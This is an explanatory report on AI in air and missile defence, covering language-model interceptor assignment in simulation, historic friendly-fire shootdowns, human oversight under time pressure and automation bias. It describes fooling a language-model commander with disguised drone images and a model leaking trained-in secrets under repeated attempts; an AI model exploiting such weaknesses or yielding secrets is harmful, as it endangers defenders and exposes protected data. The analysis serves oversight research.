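The simulation was also easy, because the targets did not manoeuvre, the interceptors were already in the air, and the software had every object's position. Each reply took one to two seconds, in which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 300 to 600 metres. A simulation can show that a model's replies are valid and that its assignments work under the simulation's assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold or how an enemy who knew about the model would try to fool it.

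*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) reports a larger comparison, again in simulation. Four defenders guarded an area against two or four intruders, with a language model making choices for both sides. When one model acted as commander and assigned every defender, intruders got through in 32% of the games. When each defender's model could only adjust its bids and an auction made the assignments, they got through in 15%. That rose to 53% when the same inexpensive model could also change the bidding formula. A more capable model did much better when allowed to change the formula, but took a median of 5.7 seconds per reply, against 2.0 for the inexpensive one. The simulation paused during every reply, so the delays did no harm.

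The study also shows that an identification error can carry over into the assignment. Ullah and colleagues gave the models pictures of the approaching objects and, in some games, replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. The more capable model, acting as commander, then left intruders without a defender in 61% of its decisions about them, up from 16% with the original pictures. A sentence in the prompt warning about disguised intruders cut this to 25%. The warning helped because the researchers already knew the disguise, and a defender facing a new one would not.

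All the defending teams used language models, so the comparison is better evidence about the auction than about whether a language model improves on an ordinary formula. For the assignment itself, conventional optimisers are faster and easier to check. A language model might be more useful beforehand, turning a commander's spoken priorities into values of V_j for a person to confirm.

### Golden Dome, Akashteer and Ukraine's interceptor drones

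Golden Dome would need to assign interceptors across many kinds of launcher. The August 2025 briefing slides obtained by Defense One call for "any sensor, any shooter", meaning a launcher could fire using data from any radar or satellite in the network. That gives the software more options, but equipment from competing manufacturers would have to exchange data reliably, which attendees called the hardest part. One attendee said AI was necessary because Russia or China could launch hundreds of missiles. At a symposium the same week, an army space officer said he wanted launchers to count their remaining missiles automatically, and an optimiser would also need that count.

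Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command-and-control system. The public statements about Golden Dome's AI are mostly plans and opinions from officials, contractors and unnamed attendees. They support the case that people alone could not coordinate such a large defence, but they are not evidence that the planned software can.

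The Indian Army already uses Akashteer, a system built by the state-owned company Bharat Electronics that combines data from many radars into one picture of the sky and shares it with air defence units. By November 2024, the army had received 107 of the 455 units on order, and it used the system in the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Indian officials credit Akashteer with a major part in stopping Pakistani drones and missiles, and the army has reportedly claimed a 100% kill rate against drones.

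Some Indian news outlets go beyond saying that Akashteer shares a radar picture and describe an "AI war-cloud" that launches attacks by itself. The kill rate does not support this claim, because the crews of the guns and missiles that destroyed the drones may have chosen the targets. Testing the official kill rate would require an independent count of the drones launched and the drones that got through. Showing what the AI contributed would also require records of which assignments the software recommended and which the crews followed. India has since offered Akashteer to the United Arab Emirates, which gives it a commercial reason to present the results favourably.

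In Ukraine's interceptor drones, AI usually means camera software that keeps the drone pointed at its target in the last seconds of flight. A person can still choose the target. Ullah and colleagues mention a report that small groups of attack drones in Ukraine decide among themselves which one strikes and when. That would be assignment by software, but not of interceptors, and Ullah and colleagues don't test the claim. Intelic's demonstration in the Netherlands had only one mock target, so it did not show how the software would divide interceptors among many targets.

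Ukrainian units that still coordinate by phone and chat may benefit more from knowing which crew has taken which drone than from a better optimiser. In Ullah and colleagues' simulation, when defenders with a perfect radio network chose their own tasks, at least two were doing the same task in 68% of the checks, but this never happened with the auction.

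## Mistaken shootdowns and false attack warnings

Air defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft because they, or their equipment, identified them as threats. Investigations of these incidents are the best public record of how people use automated air defences in combat, although most of the equipment contained no machine learning. The record is good evidence of how interceptions go wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do, because armed forces investigate the shots they regret and rarely publish their near misses.

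### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis radar detected the airliner almost at once, 87 kilometres away. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show an ordinary flight that climbed continuously, stayed inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian transponder code.

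The ship's displays were mostly right too. The one exception came early in the flight, when an operator's screen briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the transponder receiver at the area around the airport and had to re-aim it by hand to follow an aircraft, so the signal may have come from a military plane still on the runway.

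The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it could be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room pursued this. The ship radioed warnings on military and international distress frequencies, and the airliner did not answer. Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres), then held off because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. When it was within about 28 kilometres, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking his own display, and Rogers's large screens could not show altitude. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board.

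Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that the petty officer was convinced that a fighter was attacking and rejected data that did not fit. The Pentagon cleared Captain Rogers and his crew, though it faulted one officer for not verifying what he told Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The investigators rejected Iran's accusation that the United States had shot the airliner down deliberately.

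Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

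Their disagreement depends on how sure Rogers already was that the aircraft was attacking. Suppose 80% of attacking aircraft at that distance would be descending, against 5% of airliners that had just taken off. If Rogers thought an attack was 50% likely, the false report of a descent raised that to 94%, while a correct report of a climb would have lowered it to 17%. If he was already 90% sure, a correct report would still have left him at 65%. Crowe listed many reasons for suspicion, including the gunfight, the military airfield and the unanswered warnings. But Rogers had held his fire at 20 nautical miles, which suggests he still had real doubts.

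Procedure also made the crew more likely to fire. Regional instructions required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction afterwards. The Navy had also revised its rules of engagement after the attack on the Stark a year earlier, in which 37 sailors died without their ship firing a shot. The new rules stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first.

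### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot battery tracked it, and the battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot system sent a coded request for identification and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the jet.

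The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found faults at almost every step, as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending jet could match them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
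- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they lacked the codes for a second type of transponder check.
- Crews had learned to fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

The board also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". The two findings are compatible, because part of the British board's complaint was that the rules did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

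After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track, which the software labelled a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

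The standby rule was supposed to keep a person in the loop. It failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten that this order would make the system fire.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. Its public summary did not explain why the batteries made that mistake, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear.

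An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, calls this hindsight, because the crews did what they were trained to do. He has argued against using the automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but other evidence supports him. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown the software mislabelling tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not teach crews about it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky.

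The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic design was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If each of the 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft, and the two mistaken shootdowns would amount to less than one per million. The real rate was higher because no unit saw every flight. Yet those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 US Patriot engagements. With the same nine missiles, mistaken shootdowns would have had to be about 22 times rarer to make up only 1% of engagements.

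The automatic mode also worked as the Army intended. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

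According to the final report that Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published in 2021, the unit's radar detected the airliner, but the crew had not realigned the system properly after moving it, so every direction it displayed was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but appeared to be flying towards the city from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination centre. He identified the target as a threat and fired without the permission his orders required, then fired again.

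This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian government team that examined the evidence in 2021 found no sign that Iran had planned the shootdown, but it criticised the Iranian report for failing to explain senior officials' decisions, including the decision to leave the airspace open to airliners.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, F/A-18 jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, escorting the carrier, mistook one jet for an incoming missile and launched two SM-2 missiles, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second jet, which escaped, and targeted a third without firing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five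 minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Navy's brief summary, reprinted by Seawaves, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that the crew did not press the captain hard enough to reconsider. It does not describe what the ship's sensors and displays showed. The full investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness", as Air Force Times reported, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

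Equipment problems made the mistake more likely. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account of the investigation, according to which the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day and its secure communications often lost connection. If this second-hand account is right, the crew must have become used to missing or unreliable identification data, so a missing friendly reply would have been weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

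### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The statement did not give a cause or specify whether the shots came from the ground or from another aircraft.

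Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter of shooting down the F-15s (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Central Command declined to comment. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the loss as a warning about AI. Nothing in the official statement supports that reading, and if a fighter pilot fired the missiles, automation in ground-based launchers was probably not to blame.

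### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. The computers were displaying data from a training scenario that had got into the live system. US fighters took off, but officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that they had detected no launches, and declared a false alarm within about six minutes. The command later built a separate centre for testing its software.

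The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Scharre's *Army of None* describes the Soviet Union as on alert and fearing retaliation. Just after midnight, the new Soviet satellite system, Oko, signalled one American missile launch, then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Ground radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, and they then found nothing. Petrov later described his decision as roughly a 50-50 guess. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered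 as the heat of rocket engines.

Each alarm ended when people checked the warning against information that did not depend on the faulty system. They had minutes to do so because intercontinental missiles take a long time to arrive, but a warship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile may have less than a minute.

### Sorting the causes

Every shootdown involved a wrong identification, so the table shows where each error came from and what stopped it or allowed it to continue. It omits the Kuwait case because the official statement gives no cause.

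| Case | Source of the wrong identification | Data and links | People | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew took a stray code for an F-14's | Main screens lacked altitude | Nobody checked the reported descent | Ships assumed tracks from Iran were hostile |
| Tornado | Software criteria were too broad | Transponder failed; battery lacked codes and links | Crew fired early | Training stressed trust in the system |
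| F/A-18, 2003 | Software treated interference as a missile | Air defence systems shared too little data | Officer misjudged the effect of an order | Launchers on standby, software on automatic |
| Flight 752 | Crew misread a misaligned system | Message never reached the centre | Operator fired without permission | Airspace stayed open |
| Gettysburg | Ship took a returning jet for a missile | Identification equipment and links reportedly kept failing | Team did not correct the captain | Too little joint training |
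| 1979 | Computers displayed training data as real | Sensor sites could be reached directly | Officers checked with them | Training data could enter the live system |
| 1983 | Satellite system took sunlight for launches | Radars later detected nothing | Petrov doubted the warning | Duty officer assessed alarms before reporting |

Investigators found that someone in the crew had made a mistake in most of the shootdowns, partly because they can nearly always find a person who could have stopped the shot. Ding (2024) argues that choices about software development, made years earlier by procurement officials and contractors, were central to both the Vincennes and Patriot cases. The evidence is strong for Patriot, because operational tests had exposed the mislabelling before the war and software upgrades did not fully fix it. It is weaker for the Vincennes, because although the software hid the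 altitude from the captain, the petty officer and the air defence adviser could both have read the correct figure on their own consoles.

### What these cases can show about AI

Most of these cases involved no machine learning. The systems of 1979, 1983, 1988 and 2003 followed rules that engineers had written, and the public findings on the Gettysburg and Flight 752 do not attribute either shootdown to a learned model. We therefore cannot infer from these cases how often a modern recognition model would mistake a jet for a missile, or how it would respond to an enemy trying to fool it.

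These incidents are better evidence about the people using automated systems. A crew with a minute to decide will probably act on a label without knowing whether a rule or a neural network produced it. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's view that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated". This conclusion holds for any type of software, although two shootdowns in one war are a small sample to base it on.

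The Tornado case also resembles a known weakness of machine learning: a model can fail when its training data differs from the conditions where it operates. The Patriot software applied criteria drawn from missiles around the world to a sky full of friendly jets. After the accident, investigators could read those criteria and see that they were too broad. A learned model may have no such rule to read, so the same fault could be harder to find and correct.

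Apart from the stray code, the equipment on the Vincennes had the correct information, but the crew convinced themselves otherwise. The incident is therefore a poor example of a machine misleading its crew, and it supports the case for automation at least as well as the case against.

### Could better automation have prevented them?

Software could plausibly have helped the crew of the Vincennes. Crowe recommended a way to show on the main screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Software could also have flagged that the spoken reports contradicted the radar, or weighed the climb, the civilian code and the air corridor together. But software that applied the fleet's rule would, like the crew, have initially classified the airliner as an enemy.

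Better software could probably have saved the Tornado too. Narrower criteria would have helped, as would a model that could tell a jet from a much smaller missile by its radar echo. Even the existing software would have had time to correct itself if the crew had waited a little longer, though a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might not have survived the delay.

Firing was already automatic when the F/A-18 was shot down, so making it faster would not have prevented the shootdown. Better automation was needed before the firing step. Comparing the false track with data from other radars might have shown that it was false, and a plain warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have stopped the order.

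An automatic alignment check could have caught the 107-degree error before the Iranian unit fired at Flight 752, and a feed of civilian flights would have given the operator a second chance to recognise the airliner. In the Gettysburg case, the carrier group knew its own jets were returning, so software that reliably shared their positions could have prevented the mistake. Such software needs working radios and transponders, and a more capable model connected to the same failing equipment would have had the same gaps in its data. Without official findings on the cause, nobody can responsibly claim that software could have prevented the Kuwait incident.

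Stricter separation of training data from live data would have prevented the alarm of 1979. In 1983, software could have held back the satellite warning until a radar confirmed it, but this would have delayed the warning by several minutes if the attack had been real. Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a first strike. Software could have applied the same rule, but only if an engineer had thought of it beforehand.

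## What a human supervisor can catch in the time available

Even good software will sometimes pick out the wrong object, and the usual safeguard is a person who can refuse the shot. To do that, the supervisor has to notice that the system is about to fire, understand what it has identified and why, check that identification against a source the software did not use, and stop the system before it fires.

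Suppose these steps take 3, 5, 15 and 2 seconds, a total of 25, and the software first needs 20 seconds to detect, track and identify an object and assign an interceptor. Against the sea-skimming missile described earlier, the captain must launch the first interceptor by second 45 to have a chance at a second shot, which leaves just enough time for one check. If two missiles arrive together, a lone supervisor finishes the second check at second 70, five seconds after the last moment when a launch would be useful.

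A supervisor's veto becomes nominal when there is too little time to check the software's label. The supervisor can still veto, but has only that label to go on. More time doesn't help without independent information to check it against, and a second screen showing the same fused track doesn't provide any, because it repeats any mistake in the track.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists what an air traffic controller can do with an AI recommendation. The controller can accept, override or modify it, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, or switch off part of the system and work by hand. With five seconds left, the controller can realistically only accept or override the recommendation.

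A large raid can leave supervisors too little time to check every target, even when the drones are slow. Suppose the software flags 100 tracks as hostile drones and is right about 95 of them. Two supervisors then have about 250 seconds, enough for 10 checks each. With a human in the loop, the other 80 tracks get no approval, and about 76 hostile drones fly on. With a human on the loop, the system fires at all 80, including about four that are harmless. Automatic fire is clearly better if those four are the army's own drones, but it may not be if one is an airliner.

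### How people respond to AI advice

Automation bias can make someone act on wrong advice or miss a problem that the software did not flag. Most experiments measure only the first.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the friend-or-foe problem. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

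Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching can be reasonable, and these participants had good reason to take advice because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing.

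Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8% of the time, against 18% for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an exaggerated account of a system's testing could mislead even a careful crew.

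Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with advice. The comparison contains 516, which is nearly all of them.

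Other studies also disagree about whether people more often trust AI advice too much or too little. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people reversed their decisions when a robot randomly disagreed with them in a simulated threat-identification task. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage.

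Wrongly rejecting an AI's recommendation to bomb a building is usually safer than wrongly approving it, because the attack can often wait. In air defence, a wrong rejection can let a missile through. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 proposed shots, 10 of them wrong, and stops nine of those but also blocks 5% of the correct ones, or about 50. The review is worthwhile only if a mistaken shot is at least 5.5 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat.

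Time pressure seems to make people rely on advice more, though the measured effect is modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants judged pathology images with AI advice. Their average reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more target items. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid than without one. Neither task involved a threat to the participants themselves, so we cannot infer from these figures how a crew under attack would perform.

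### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with working battle managers in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in summer 2025, seven development teams built software to choose a weapon for an identified target, and crews using it competed against crews without it. In the service's own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software responded in under 10 seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams and was about as accurate.

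Major General Robert Claude, whose team led the series, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took about 8 seconds and the operators about 16 minutes, but that some of the software's options were not viable. It could, for example, recommend a heat-seeking weapon in cloudy weather. Claude also said the software produced 10 options and the operators three, a much smaller gap than the one Henley gave.

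More options also mean more to check. Two of the vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 10 seconds each, reviewing 6,000 solutions would take one person almost 17 hours. In practice, a supervisor would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so most of what the supervisor saw would depend on that ranking.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, British and Canadian crews planned whole operations. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, in a scenario that Air Force training does not usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’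 experiment* (2026) points out. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore poor evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

DASH is good evidence for using software to generate options, but it doesn't show how well people catch the bad ones. Neither Henley nor The War Zone reports how many unusable options the operators spotted or how many they approved. After a follow-up experiment in May 2026, the officer in charge said early data again showed faster decisions, though the analysis was unfinished (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

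### Why a reliable system is hard to overrule

People check a system less as its record improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In Kahn and colleagues' own experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had more reason to doubt it than the crew of a system that is nearly always right.

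Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose a system has been wrong once in 500 engagements, and a supervisor then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right. The chance that the system is wrong is still only about 4%. But if a war has just started and the system is now wrong one time in 10, the same evidence raises the chance to 69%. A supervisor who relies on the peacetime record will approve a shot they should have stopped.

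Skill also fades without practice. An operator who once identified 50 aircraft a week by hand will identify about one a fortnight if software handles 99% of them. The remaining aircraft are likely to be the hardest to identify. Annett and Giordano argue that as a system proves fast and consistent, people question it less and may come to give its reasoning more weight than their own.

Instructors can train crews by feeding in wrong labels and counting how many the crews catch. Doing this during live duty would keep crews more alert than an annual exercise would, but a fake track on a live screen could cause a real launch. In 1979, data from a training exercise caused a false alarm.

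### The dispute over waiting for a person

Lieutenant General Gainey's best argument for letting defences act without waiting for a person is that, in a raid like the one above, requiring approval leaves most of the drones free to attack. His proposal depends on the system being accurate enough to trust, but he has not said publicly what error rate would qualify. Defense One adds that Phalanx, the usual precedent, works at sea, where a wrong shot is less likely to hit bystanders. Gainey himself considers it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people to the defence. More sensors could detect drones earlier and give crews more time to check them.

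Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, makes a related argument about trust. Barrett reports that he told a panel that people should begin in the loop and eventually start the process and then stay out of it. He described directed-energy weapons, which disable drones with beams instead of missiles, as cheap to fire and unlikely to harm bystanders. They would also save scarce interceptors.

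A low cost per shot strengthens the case for firing at small drones, but hitting a crewed aircraft would be just as harmful. Hiatt's company also sells these weapons. A long run of successes can build trust without showing how the system would handle a new kind of attack. His proposal would be stronger if it removed human approval for one type of target at a time, after tests in which outsiders choose the conditions.

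Critics answer that a person's approval may already mean little. At a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, which makes its mistakes harder to anticipate.

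The evidence on time pressure and trust supports Mysyshyn's point, but it doesn't follow that slower air defence would be safer. The hearing was mostly about strikes on people and buildings. It opened with the story of a US squad leader in Iraq who held fire on two men with a machine gun after seeing panic on one man's face. The two men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An air defence crew rarely has evidence like that, and may learn nothing from a few more seconds with the same radar track. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another witness, noted that AI can also help verify intelligence and prioritise defences against drones and ballistic missiles.

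Both sides could test their claims by inserting wrong recommendations into realistic exercises and counting how many the crew stops. If a crew stops 2 out of 50, its approval adds little protection. If it stops 40, removing that approval would do serious harm, and Gainey would have to show that requiring it does more harm by letting drones through.

### Designs that save time for the hard cases

A commander can approve firing in advance within a zone or at a type of threat. For example, they might allow the system to fire for the next two hours at anything small and fast that approaches a base from the sea. The commander has time to think and consult, but decides without seeing the particular object. The permission can also become dangerous if conditions change, as when Patriot batteries applied criteria written for missiles to friendly jets. An expiry time limits that risk, though an attack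 could come just after the permission lapses.

Another option is to let the system fire automatically only at uncrewed objects. In the 100-drone raid, if only 20 tracks could plausibly be crewed aircraft, two supervisors could check all of them while the system dealt with the rest. But software usually decides which objects are uncrewed. If 1 in 500 objects labeled uncrewed were really a light aircraft, 100 automatic shots would carry an 18% chance of firing at at least one light aircraft. The rule is much safer in Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, than beside a working airport. An enemy could also make drones resemble light aircraft to use up the supervisors' time.

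The choice of weapon can help too. MADIS, a vehicle-mounted US Marine Corps system, can jam a drone's signals, launch a missile or fire a cannon. If jamming were automatic but the missile and cannon needed human approval, many mistakes would be less deadly. But jamming may not stop a drone that navigates by itself, and Gainey says adversaries are adding autonomy to evade US defences.

Displays can draw attention to evidence against the recommendation, such as the climb that the Vincennes crew missed, but each addition to a display also takes attention. In a simulated naval air defence task, *Supporting dynamic change detection* found that a display meant to help people notice changes increased both their workload and the share of hostile aircraft that hit the ship.

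The content of the display matters as well. Transparency helped in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, but confidence scores did not. The Pentagon wants those scores on every alert from its new threat-tracking software. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A crew can check "climbing, civilian code" more easily than a paragraph of reasoning. People also rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. That takes extra seconds, which a crew has against a slow drone but may not have against a missile.

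Finally, designers have to choose what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Holding fire by default protects airliners, but in the 100-drone raid it lets about 76 real drones through. The default can differ by type of object, so that the system holds fire on anything that might carry people and fires at small drones close to their target.

When the default is to fire, the system can wait until the last useful moment so that the supervisor has as long as possible to object. Against the sea-skimming missile, waiting adds 20 seconds for checking but commits the crew to a salvo, which uses more interceptors than shoot-look-shoot.

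## What can go wrong when AI reads or learns from military data

Interception software needs secret data that armed forces spread across many offices and networks. An AI model is most useful when it can draw on all of this data at once, but then a single mistake or dishonest user can expose far more of it.

### What the software needs and what an enemy would gain

| Data | What the software uses it for | What an enemy could do with it |
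|---|---|---|
| Radar signatures of aircraft and missiles | Identifying tracks, telling warheads from decoys | Build more convincing decoys or disguise an attacking drone |
| Positions of friendly aircraft, launchers and troops | Avoiding friendly fire, working out what a threat endangers | Attack them or fly around them |
| Interceptor stocks | Assigning interceptors and saving some for later | Work out how large a raid would exhaust the defence |
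| Intelligence reports | Estimating what kind of attack to expect, choosing targets for strikes | Learn what the other side knows and how it found out |

Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each threat. An enemy who knows both figures can expect the battery to have no interceptors left for the ninth missile. If the enemy knew that the battery fires two at each threat, but only that it has between 16 and 64 interceptors, they would need 33 missiles to be sure of exhausting its supply and getting one through unopposed.

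An attack in Kuwait shows the value to an attacker of knowing positions and defences. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone that radar failed to detect hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, killing six soldiers and wounding 35 troops, according to the Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*. Soldiers told Army investigators that small drones had hovered over the port the night before, and some thought they were testing the defences and recording how people reacted to alarms. "They knew when, where, and how to hit us," one soldier said. Iran could have learned all this by watching, so the attack isn't evidence of a leak.

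### Reading secret data and learning from it

A model can read a secret document or learn from it. With retrieval, the model only reads. When a user asks a question, a program searches an archive, leaves out documents the user isn't allowed to see, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. The model answers from those passages but doesn't change. When somebody else asks a question, the program searches again with that person's permissions.

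Each training document slightly adjusts the numbers that make up a model, so each number reflects many documents. No part of the model corresponds to a single file that an administrator could lock, and every user's question runs through the same numbers. As a result, nobody can reliably give one user access to something the model has learned while withholding it from another.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but it may not refuse every time. If a model reveals a secret once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

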